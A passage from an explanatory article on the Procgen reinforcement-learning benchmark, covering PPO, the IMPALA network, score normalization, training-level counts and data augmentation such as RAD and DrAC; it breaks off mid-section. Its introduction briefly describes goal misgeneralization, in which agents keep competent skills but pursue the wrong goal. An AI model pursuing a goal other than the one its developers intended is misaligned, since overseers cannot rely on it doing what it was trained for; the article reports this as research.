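# Procgen in reinforcement-learning generalization research, and its reuse to study goal misgeneralization

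## What Procgen is and how agents are scored on it

Procgen, or Procgen Benchmark, is a collection of 16 small video games that the AI company OpenAI released in December 2019 for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The name is short for procedural generation, meaning that a program builds each game's levels instead of a human designer. The supply of levels is practically unlimited, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The benchmark grew out of a single game, CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used that game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to show that agents overfit to surprisingly large sets of levels. The most common benchmarks of the time could not detect this overfitting because they used the same environments for training and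 testing.

Researchers have used Procgen games to study two reasons an agent might do well in training and badly on something new. The first is that its skill transfers poorly. OpenAI's release post, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), asks whether agents learn a relevant skill or roughly memorize particular sequences of moves. An agent that has only memorized moves will fail on an unfamiliar layout. AI-safety researchers later added a second reason, which is that the skill transfers but the agent pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that still run and jump competently, but toward the wrong place.

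### Agents, policies and values

An agent is a program that receives an image of the game, picks an action, and then receives the next image and sometimes a reward. An episode is one run through a level, which ends when the player wins, dies or runs out of time. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Its policy is the part that gives a probability to each action for a given image, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

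During training, later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in the Procgen technical paper *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, multiply a reward by γ = 0.999 for every step of delay, so a reward of 10 that is 50 steps ahead counts as about 9.5. The value function, or critic, predicts the return, which is the sum of these discounted future rewards, from a given image.

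The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 6 for a frame where the character stands before a chasm, and jumping leads to an average return of 8. Jumping then has an advantage of +2, and walking into the chasm, which ends the episode with no further reward, has an advantage of −6. Training algorithms use advantages because the return alone doesn't reliably separate good actions from poor ones, since an agent on an easy level can make several poor moves and still collect the full reward.

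### The games

Procgen generates each level from an integer seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The seed determines the layout, the backgrounds and figures, and where and when enemies appear, while the basic rules of the game stay fixed. The games are also deterministic, so the same actions on the same level lead to the same result. An agent could in principle memorize a fixed list of moves for each level, which is why the choice of test levels matters.

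In all 16 games, the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counts only 4 to 11 actions with distinct effects, depending on the game. By default, the agent sees only the current image. Cobbe and colleagues tried giving it the last four images and found little difference in most games. They believe more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable.

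Six of the games work as follows:

- **CoinRun.** The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else gives a reward.
- **Maze.** A mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells.
- **Heist.** The player must steal a gem that lies behind coloured locks in a maze, and needs a key of the matching colour for each lock.
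- **Ninja.** A ninja jumps across narrow ledges, avoids bombs or clears them with throwing stars, and earns 10 for the mushroom at the end of the level.
- **BigFish.** A small fish grows by eating smaller ones, for a small reward each time and a large one when it outgrows all the others. Touching a bigger fish ends the episode.
- **Jumper.** A bunny searches an open world of platforms and spikes for a carrot, with an on-screen compass that gives direction and distance.

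The other ten are StarPilot, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Chaser, Miner, Leaper, Climber, Plunder and BossFight. Several borrow from classic arcade games. For example, Leaper resembles *Frogger* and Chaser resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*.

### Training levels and held-out levels

Cobbe and colleagues recommend two protocols. In the easy one, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, a step being one image and one action. In the hard one, it trains on 500 more difficult levels for 200 million steps. Training takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor for an easy game and about 24 for a hard one, which probably explains why most researchers chose the easy setting, as *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, call their protocol "hard" but train for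 only 100 million steps, so comparing "hard" results from different papers requires checking the number of training steps first.

After training, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on levels drawn from the full range of seeds. This range includes the training levels, but the overlap is negligible because CoinRun alone has 2³² seeds, over four billion. Some teams remove the overlap altogether. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and only seeds from 200 upward for testing. With either method, the test levels are effectively held out from training. They still come from the same generator, so any regularity in it appears in both sets, such as the coin's position at the far right in CoinRun.

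Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, state the setting formally. Each game is a probability distribution q over decision problems, and each level is one problem m drawn from q, with its own states, images, transition rule and reward rule. The problems are partially observed, because the agent receives an image and not the full state of the game. A single frame of CoinRun, for example, does not show how fast the character is moving. Training gives access to a finite sample m₁, …, mₙ, with n = 200 in the easy protocol. The aim is nevertheless a policy π that does well over the whole distribution, that is, one that maximizes

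J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Rₘ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with m drawn from q,

where Rₘ(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ of level m.

The generalization gap compares the sample with the distribution. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

gap(π) = (expected return on the training levels) − (expected return on the test levels).

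An agent that averages 9 on its training levels and 8 on held-out levels has a gap of 1. The gap is hard to interpret without the held-out return, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about 0. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

### Proximal policy optimization

Nearly every remedy for the gap builds on one training algorithm or compares itself with it: proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. With the settings that Cobbe and colleagues chose for the easy protocol, one round runs like this:

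1. The current policy plays 256 steps in each of 64 parallel copies of the game, which yields 16,384 steps of experience.
2. The algorithm estimates the advantage of every action the agent took. It first computes the critic's error at each step, δₜ = rewardₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the critic's prediction. It then adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights: Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95.
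3. It passes over this experience three times, in eight batches per pass, and after each batch adjusts the network so that actions with positive advantages become more probable and actions with negative advantages less so.
4. It discards the experience and starts again with the new policy.

A budget of 25 million steps allows about 1,500 such rounds.

The third step is the delicate one. The old policy gathered the experience, and every adjustment moves the new policy further away from it, so the advantage estimates become less and less relevant. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same experience often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO limits the damage by means of a probability ratio,

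r = π(a|s) / πold(a|s),

which is the probability the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it. The ratio starts at 1. For each step of experience, the algorithm then maximizes

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where the clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2, since ε is 0.2 on Procgen.

If an action has an advantage of +2 and its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, then r = 1.5. The unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 however much more probable the action becomes, so raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. If the advantage is −2 with the same ratio, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and the minimum is the unclipped −3.0. The policy has made a bad action more likely, and lowering the action's probability still improves the objective. Taking the minimum thus ignores a large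 change in the ratio when the change would improve the objective, and counts it when the change makes the objective worse.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

### The shared network

The policy and the value function are usually two outputs of one neural network. Its design comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), where DeepMind researchers built it for a distributed training system of the same name. The network is convolutional, meaning its layers slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns.

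Trumpp and colleagues describe the standard version of the network, which passes the image through three blocks. Each block applies one convolutional layer, halves the height and width of the result, and then applies two residual units. A residual unit is a pair of convolutional layers whose output the network adds back to their input. The three blocks contain 15 convolutional layers. They shrink the 64 by 64 image to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8, leaving 32 numbers at each position. The network then compresses these 2,048 numbers to 256. Two small output layers take the 256 numbers as input. The actor computes the 15 action probabilities, and the critic computes the predicted return.

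Because most of the network serves both purposes, PPO has to train both at once. Schulman and colleagues combine the terms in a single objective:

(clipped policy term) − c₁ · (V − Vtarget)² + c₂ · (entropy).

The middle term penalizes errors in the critic's prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, and a small bonus for it (c₂ = 0.01 on Procgen) keeps the agent trying different actions. The policy and critic share a network, so an error in the value prediction changes the same features that the policy uses to choose actions. Researchers share the network to learn better features and save computation, according to Raileanu and Fergus, who regard the sharing as a cause of overfitting.

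### Two kinds of normalized score

Raw returns mean different things in different games. A perfect CoinRun agent earns 10 and a perfect BigFish agent earns 40. To average over the suite, Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R into a normalized return,

(R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin),

with two fixed constants per game and difficulty setting. Rmax is the highest return that is possible in principle, or a practical estimate of it. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum is not obvious, it is the score of PPO after 8 billion steps of training. Rmin is the return of a policy that trained with its images blanked out, so a normalized return of 0 corresponds to playing blind. Random play is a different reference point, and Keshari measured it below Rmin in most of the eight games in that study.

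For CoinRun, Rmin is 5 and Rmax is 10. Since the coin is the only reward, a mean return of 9 means the agent reached it in nine out of ten episodes, and an Rmin of 5 means a blind agent reaches it about half the time. A return of 9 on training levels normalizes to (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8, and a return of 8 on held-out levels normalizes to 0.6, so the raw gap of 1 becomes a normalized gap of 0.2. In BigFish on the easy setting, where Rmin is 1 and Rmax is 40, the same raw gap becomes a normalized gap of less than 0.03.

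Many papers on remedies report a PPO-normalized score instead. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) divides a method's average return in each game by PPO's, expresses the result as a percentage, and aggregates over the 16 games. These percentages are not interchangeable with percentages based on normalized return. If PPO gets 8 on held-out CoinRun levels and a new method gets 9, the new method's PPO-normalized score is 112.5%, but its normalized return is 0.8 to PPO's 0.6, which is a third higher.

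The PPO-normalized score also hides the generalization gap. Raileanu and colleagues scale training and test returns separately, so PPO scores 100 on both no matter how badly it overfits. In their results, mixreg, a method that trains on blended images, averages 104.2 on training levels and 114.6 on held-out levels. The higher test score means that mixreg beats PPO by a wider margin on held-out levels, not that it plays better there than on training levels.

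### Generalization and sample efficiency

Procgen also measures sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of steps. For this, Cobbe and colleagues train and test the agent on the full distribution of levels. The agent sees a new level in almost every episode, so it has no fixed set to memorize. To measure generalization, they restrict training to the 200 or 500 levels and still test on the full distribution.

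A 2020 NeurIPS competition measured both sample efficiency and generalization. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report results for ten finalists on the 16 public games and four new, secret ones. Both tracks allowed 8 million training steps, but only the generalization track limited training to 200 levels. The organizers' PPO baseline had a mean normalized return of 0.37 with unlimited levels and 0.20 with the limit. One team won both tracks, but the other teams' rankings differed considerably between them. MSRL came second in generalization and seventh in sample efficiency, while João Schapke came eighth in generalization and second in sample efficiency.

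In their earlier work on CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues warned that faster learning on unlimited levels does not necessarily bring better generalization. They argued that well-chosen training settings can speed up learning but do little for an agent trained on only a fixed set of levels.

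## More levels and larger networks as the remedy

The earliest account of the generalization gap on Procgen treats it as ordinary overfitting, to be remedied by training a larger network on more levels. An agent that trains on a few hundred levels can collect nearly all the reward by learning the peculiarities of each. With thousands of levels, the agent has too little time to learn a separate solution for each, while a policy that works across levels earns reward on all of them. Such a policy also needs a network with enough capacity, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that small networks are often difficult to train at all on levels as varied as Procgen's.

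### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. For each game, they built training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, trained PPO on each set for 200 million steps, and tested the agents on held-out levels. An agent with 100 levels therefore spent about two million steps on each level, while an agent with 100,000 levels spent about 2,000.

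In almost every game, the agents overfit strongly to the small sets of training levels. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance, 20 times the 500 used in the hard protocol. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because it is near the point where generalization begins, so researchers who follow the protocol should expect their baseline agents to overfit.

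More surprisingly, training returns in many games rose with the number of levels once the set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, training performance usually falls as the set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent trained on many levels of widely varying difficulty can learn a skill on an easy level that gets it through a harder one.

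Both trends appear in earlier results on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins scattered over a larger level. Cobbe and colleagues measured a training return of 14.0 with 100 training levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with 409,600. The return probably fell at first because memorizing the levels became harder, and rose later because the agents were learning skills that carried over between levels.

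Training on varied levels also helps an agent find rewards. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues picked a single hard level on which random moves almost never lead to a reward. PPO trained on that one level for 200 million steps and ended with a mean return of 0 in all eight games. More levels can therefore raise the held-out return both by making memorization less useful, which reduces overfitting, and by making the game easier to learn, which is a separate benefit.

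The original CoinRun experiment shows how the number of levels and network size interact. Cobbe and colleagues compared the 15-layer IMPALA network with the Nature network, which is named after the journal and has three convolutional layers. DeepMind had used the Nature network for Atari games. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

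| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, held-out | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

At least in this game, a larger network did not make up for having few training levels. With 100 training levels, the larger and smaller networks both solved about two thirds of the held-out levels. With 4,000, the larger network solved 17 percentage points more than the smaller one.

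The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same work, where the agent sees only the cells around it, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training levels and fell to about 1 point with 64,000.

Later research on *Super Mario Bros.* found that training on more levels does not always improve performance on new ones. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones, counting a level as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. An agent with extra rewards for coins and power-ups won 20.2% of the new levels after training on 100 levels and 85.5% after training on 50,000. But an agent with extra rewards for killing enemies peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps,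 so each level came up less often in the largest set, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies may take more practice. They varied only the number of levels and did not measure how much the levels differed from one another.

*Witness* (2026), a study of puzzle games, found much less need for variety. Its starting model could already complete some levels before any reinforcement learning. It then trained on fixed levels, and its gains carried over to unseen boards with the same rules. The results may differ from Procgen's because Procgen agents start from random weights and have to learn everything, including how to interpret images, from their training levels.

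### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

In many classic video games the levels come in a fixed order, and researchers used to train and test agents on the same sequence. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this setup to find out what such agents learn. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on each time it completed a level, until it failed. In principle it could reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth in any game, even on the easy setting. For the test, the researchers changed only the order, drawing the levels at random.

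In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training curves suggested real progress. But they did so badly on random sequences of levels that Cobbe and colleagues concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

This is a severe case of training on too few levels. Every episode includes the first level, but only successful episodes reach the tenth, so most of the experience comes from the first few levels, where an agent can repeat moves that worked. The experiment is strong evidence that training return can mislead, though it doesn't show what the agents learned instead of the game.

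### Wider networks

To test network size, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in every convolutional layer of the IMPALA network by a factor k of 1, 2 or 4. A channel is the output of one filter. The number of parameters grows by about k², so the widest network had about 16 times as many as the narrowest. They divided the learning rate by √k and kept the other settings the same. They also tested a fourth, smaller model, the Nature network.

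Wider networks did significantly better on held-out levels after training on 500 levels. They also learned faster on unlimited levels, so part of their advantage on held-out levels probably comes from learning the games better, not from overfitting less. The Nature network almost completely failed to train. This supports the claim that Procgen needs a capable network, but it isn't a case of overfitting, because the network didn't learn the games.

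Greater width does not help every algorithm. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) studied Rainbow, mainly on Atari games. Rainbow learns the value of each action instead of a separate policy. Making all its layers four times as wide lowered its scores. Widening only the first layer after the convolutional ones, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one, lowered them by almost the same amount. Sokar and Castro concluded that the connection between the convolutional layers and the layer after them causes most of the trouble.

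### A change of pooling

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) found the same weak point on Procgen, partly because a programming mistake had removed most of that layer's weights and the agent still played well.

The standard IMPALA network flattens its 32 final feature maps into 2,048 numbers, and the next layer has separate weights for each. That layer holds 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters. It also has to learn separately what the same pattern means in each part of the image. Impoola averages each map over its 64 positions instead:

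g_c = (1/64) · Σᵢ Σⱼ F_c(i, j),

where F_c is the map for channel c. This leaves 32 numbers instead of 2,048. The agent doesn't become blind to position, because convolutional layers can work out where things are from the edges of the image.

With PPO on the easy setting, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the largest standard network tested, with 35% fewer parameters. At twice the standard width, the two networks' scores were much closer on training levels than on held-out levels, so most of the improvement there was in generalization. On the hard setting, Impoola scored higher on both training and held-out levels.

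Trumpp and colleagues think averaging may help by making the policy less sensitive to where objects appear. To test this, they shifted all the fish in BigFish images by up to 8 pixels in each direction over an unchanged background, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The fish kept their positions relative to one another, so the best action should hardly change. The standard network's probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's changed much less. The gains were also largest in games where the view doesn't follow the player and objects can appear anywhere in the image. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the standard network did better early in training on the easy setting, but this advantage faded on the hard setting.

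These results weaken the claim that size itself is the remedy. At twice the standard width, Impoola generalizes better than the ordinary network with far fewer parameters (409,488 versus 1,441,680). Both networks still gain from more width, but the arrangement of the parameters seems to matter at least as much as their number.

### More frames and more scale

In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started from a different weakness, that a single image does not show how things are moving. They gave the agent the last 8 images and used 3D convolutions, whose filters slide over time as well as height and width. A larger version used 16 images and twice as many channels.

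The optimality gap is the average distance between an agent's normalized return and a perfect score of 1. After training on 200 levels, the larger version cut this gap from 0.58 to 0.36 on the test levels. Unlike the generalization gap, the optimality gap compares test returns with perfect play and ignores training returns. The baseline was VSOP rather than PPO. VSOP is an algorithm that uses random variation in its policy network to explore more.

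PPO did not benefit when Jesson and Jiang gave it 8 images and 3D convolutions, and in some games it got worse. They suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a larger model to use, and that a larger model is more prone to memorize repeated data. Their PPO agent had the standard number of channels, so this result doesn't contradict the gain from width that Cobbe and colleagues found with PPO. The experiment also doesn't show how much of VSOP's improvement came from width, because the larger version changed both the width and the number of images, and memory limits forced changes to the batch size and learning rate.

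### A million parallel environments

In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) offer another reason why more experience might not help PPO. If the policy changes too much in one round based on too small a batch, the updates are mostly noise, and the policy bounces around a good solution without settling on it. Running more copies of the environment in parallel makes each batch larger and makes the policy change less for a given amount of experience.

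They tested this on Kinetix, a generator of two-dimensional physics tasks. Under the standard configuration, the agent soon stopped improving and later got worse. With more than a million parallel environments on 128 GPUs, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps. By comparison, Procgen's easy protocol uses 64 parallel environments and 25 million steps.

Beukman and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same full distribution of tasks, so they did not measure a generalization gap, and they did not test Procgen. Extra copies of the environment also add variety in Kinetix because nearly every copy runs a different task, whereas under Procgen's easy protocol they would only replay the same 200 levels. The finding matters for the other end of the level sweep, where an agent has unlimited levels but can still stop learning because of how PPO updates the policy.

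### Prioritized level replay

An agent can also make better use of the levels it already has. PPO normally picks its next training level uniformly at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) argues that an agent learns little from levels it has mastered or levels far beyond its ability, and should return more often to those in between.

Their method finds these levels by looking at the critic's errors. After each episode of T steps, it gives the level a score,

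S = (1/T) · Σₜ |Aₜ|,

where Aₜ is the advantage estimate that PPO already computes. On a level the agent always solves, the critic expects success and is right. On a hopeless level it expects failure and is right again. The errors are large on levels that the agent has begun to solve but can't yet solve reliably.

The method then ranks the levels by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and replays level i with probability

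P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ),

where cᵢ is the number of episodes since level i last came up. The second term brings back neglected levels, whose scores are out of date because the policy has changed since. In the Procgen experiments, Jiang and colleagues found gains only when they combined both terms.

Prioritized Level Replay sets both β and ρ to 0.1 on Procgen. The exponent 1/β is therefore 10, so the second-ranked level has only 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. At any moment, about 90% of replays go to the level with the highest score. That score should fall as the critic learns to predict the level's returns, and another level then takes its place.

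With 200 training levels on the easy setting, prioritized level replay raised PPO's held-out score from 100 to 128.3 on the PPO-normalized scale. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, but its size varied widely. The return in BigFish rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 points of the 28-point gain, while the return in Maze stayed at 5.5. UCB-DrAC, a data-augmentation method, scored 129.8 alone and 176.4 when combined with prioritized level replay.

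Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with levels of known difficulty. The agent moved from easier to harder levels during training, although the method had no information about difficulty. In one of these environments, an agent trained with the method on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one trained on levels drawn uniformly from about 4 billion. These results support the idea of an implicit curriculum and suggest that the order of the levels can matter more than their number.

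The gain depends on the training algorithm, though. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) reproduced the improvement over PPO on ten Procgen games. They then added level replay to phasic policy gradient, an extension of PPO that trains the policy and the value function separately. With the default settings, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling. When they tripled the passes over the data for training the value function, it did only as well as with uniform sampling.

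Sullivan and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value predictions led to poor level scores. A second experiment fits this explanation. When they delayed the choice of levels, so that it relied on older predictions, the benefit for PPO shrank almost to nothing. They also found no lasting benefit in two more complex games, NetHack and Neural MMO. In NetHack, two runs from the same seed can diverge within a few steps, so the score from one run does not reliably predict the score from the next.

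### Limits of the remedy

More levels are an effective remedy where a generator exists, and they often take little effort to produce, but many real tasks have no generator. Jiang and colleagues give the example of driving, where a completely faithful simulation would require solving the driving problem itself. A robot at work also can't always restart a situation. Jiang and colleagues still expect simulated training to be useful preparation, since practice in the real world is slow, expensive and risky.

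More levels also add only the variety that the generator provides. Moving the coin in CoinRun would be a different kind of diversity.

The level sweep also doesn't show what an agent learns from a small set of levels. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels solved about two thirds of the held-out levels, so they had probably learned something general but missed something else. They may have memorized sequences of moves or tied their actions to the colour of a background. The shared network may also have learned features that predict the return on particular levels but are useless on others. Training on ten thousand levels would reduce all of these problems at once, so better test results wouldn't show which of them had caused the failures. A researcher who has only 200 levels needs to know which one to correct.

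## Data augmentation as the remedy: RAD and DrAC

Data augmentation trains an agent on randomly altered copies of its images, which should stop it from basing its actions on details such as background colour. With only 200 training levels, a planet in the background can identify a level as reliably as the obstacles do, so an agent could learn to jump whenever that planet is in the corner. That rule earns reward on the training level but fails everywhere else. If augmentation keeps moving the planet or changing its colour, only a rule that depends on the obstacles still works.

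Computer vision researchers had long trained image classifiers on flipped and cropped pictures, and Cobbe and colleagues had found that covering small patches of the image helped on CoinRun. Augmentation also doesn't require a level generator, which makes it attractive to someone who has 200 levels and can't make more.

### Eight ways to alter an image

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, put the idea into its simplest form, which they named RAD. The agent plays on ordinary images. Before each training update, RAD alters the images in the batch and passes them to a learning algorithm that is otherwise unchanged. It varies the alteration from one part of the batch to another but keeps it constant over time, so that it doesn't look like movement in the game. They tried eight alterations:

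- Crop: cut a random patch out of the image.
- Grayscale: remove the colour, with some probability.
- Cutout: cover a small random patch in black.
- Cutout-colour: cover the patch in a random colour.
- Flip: mirror the image left to right, at random.
- Rotate: turn the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Random convolution: pass the image through a convolutional layer with random weights, which changes its colours.
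- Colour jitter: add noise to the hue, saturation and brightness.

Cropping both shifts the picture and hides its edges. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately on a simulated walking robot and found that the benefit came from the shift, while hiding the edges had little effect. In some cases, shifting the picture within a frame two pixels taller and wider was enough. This fits the sensitivity to position that Trumpp and colleagues later found in BigFish. Cropping the training images and using average pooling in the network may well correct the same weakness.

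### RAD on three games

Laskin and colleagues trained PPO with each augmentation on the Procgen games BigFish, StarPilot and Jumper. They used the easy setting, with 100 or 200 training levels, and trained for 20 million steps. The table gives the mean return on held-out levels over three runs.

| Alteration | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 | StarPilot, 100 | StarPilot, 200 | Jumper, 100 | Jumper, 200 |
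|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Cutout-colour | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Rotate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
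| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Cropping raised the BigFish return with 200 training levels from 4.3 to 6.7, a gain of 56%, while the other seven augmentations all lowered it. In StarPilot, cropping and the two kinds of cutout each added about 4 points, but random convolution nearly halved the score. Whether augmentation helps therefore depends on which one is used, even within a single game.

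In Jumper with 200 training levels, every alteration scored below plain PPO. Laskin and colleagues explain that new Jumper levels differ mainly in map layout, which changing colours or positions does not imitate, and that the game probably requires an agent with memory. But with 100 levels, five of the eight alterations scored above PPO. These differences are only a few tenths of a point over three runs, so each result is weak evidence on its own.

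Laskin and colleagues also state that RAD with 100 levels outperforms PPO with 200 on both BigFish and StarPilot, and conclude that augmentation can be more effective than adding levels. This holds on BigFish, where cropping scored 5.4 against PPO's 4.3. On StarPilot, cropping only tied with PPO at 20.3. Cutout-colour scored higher, at 22.4, but its standard deviation of 2.1 was as large as its lead. The claim is therefore true only if you pick a different augmentation for each game after seeing the test scores. The comparison of 100 levels with 200 is also at the low end of the range that Cobbe and colleagues studied, so it doesn't show how augmentation compares with training on thousands of levels.

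### Unfamiliar colours and scenery

To test the effect of appearance more directly, Laskin and colleagues used a modified CoinRun in which each theme sets the style of the background, floor, character and moving obstacles. They trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the themes, then tested them on 1,000 different levels that used the other half.

In this experiment, random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour all improved the agents more than cropping did, although random convolution had been the worst alteration on BigFish and StarPilot. This is probably because these alterations change colours, and the test levels differed in colour from the training levels. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can depend on irrelevant colours and that varying the colours during training reduces this dependence. It also suggests that an alteration helps most when it resembles the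 difference between the training and test levels, which a researcher may not know in advance.

### How altered images disturb PPO

Raileanu and colleagues objected that RAD is unsound when the algorithm is PPO. PPO tries to increase the average advantage of the new policy's actions. For one image s, that average is

J = Σₐ π(a|s) · A(s, a).

But the old policy chose the actions in PPO's experience, so PPO cannot average over the new policy's choices directly. Multiplying and dividing by the old probabilities solves the problem:

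J = Σₐ πold(a|s) · [π(a|s) / πold(a|s)] · A(s, a).

This is an average over the actions the old policy took, each weighted by the probability ratio. Now suppose that training replaces s with an altered image f(s) when it computes the new probability, but keeps the old probability that PPO stored during play. The ratio becomes

r = π(a|f(s)) / πold(a|s).

Before the first update of a round, the ratio should be 1 for every action. With the altered image, it can take almost any value, because nothing forces the network to give the same output for both images.

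If an action has probability 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on the altered one, the ratio starts at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the action is bad, with an advantage of −2. The unclipped term is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. Clipping at 0.2 keeps the ratio from falling below 0.8, so the clipped term is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. PPO takes the minimum, −1.6, which a small change in the policy does not alter, so the gradient is zero. This sample therefore does nothing to discourage a bad action that the agent still takes 80% of the time on the original image. With a correct ratio of 1, PPO would have lowered the action's probability.

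When the alteration instead makes a good action much more likely, PPO learns nothing from that action. If the probability is 0.2 on the original image and 0.8 on the altered one, the ratio starts at 4. An advantage of +2 then gives an unclipped term of 8 and a clipped term of 2.4, so the minimum is again a constant. The clip is meant to limit how far training moves the policy, but here the ratio also includes the effect of altering the image.

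RAD may not work this way. According to Laskin and colleagues, every image in PPO's objective receives the same alteration. If that includes the image used to compute the old probability, the ratio is π(a|f(s)) / πold(a|f(s)), which starts at 1, and the example above can't arise. Raileanu and colleagues reply that this version is wrong too, because the old policy chose its actions from the original image. In the example, the agent takes the action in 80% of cases, but the policy would take it in only 20% if it saw the altered image, so the average gives the action four times the weight it should. This seems a milder fault, since PPO still makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

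When Raileanu and colleagues ran RAD with grayscale and random convolution on Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, it did significantly worse than plain PPO on held-out levels. Their own method did as well as PPO or better with the same alterations. This does not prove that the ratio caused RAD's poor results, because their method also keeps training on unaltered images, which are the kind the agent has to act on.

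### DrAC's two penalties

Raileanu and colleagues named their method data-regularized actor-critic, or DrAC. It leaves the PPO objective alone and computes it from the original images. The altered copies enter only through two penalties. One compares the action probabilities on the original image with those on the altered copy:

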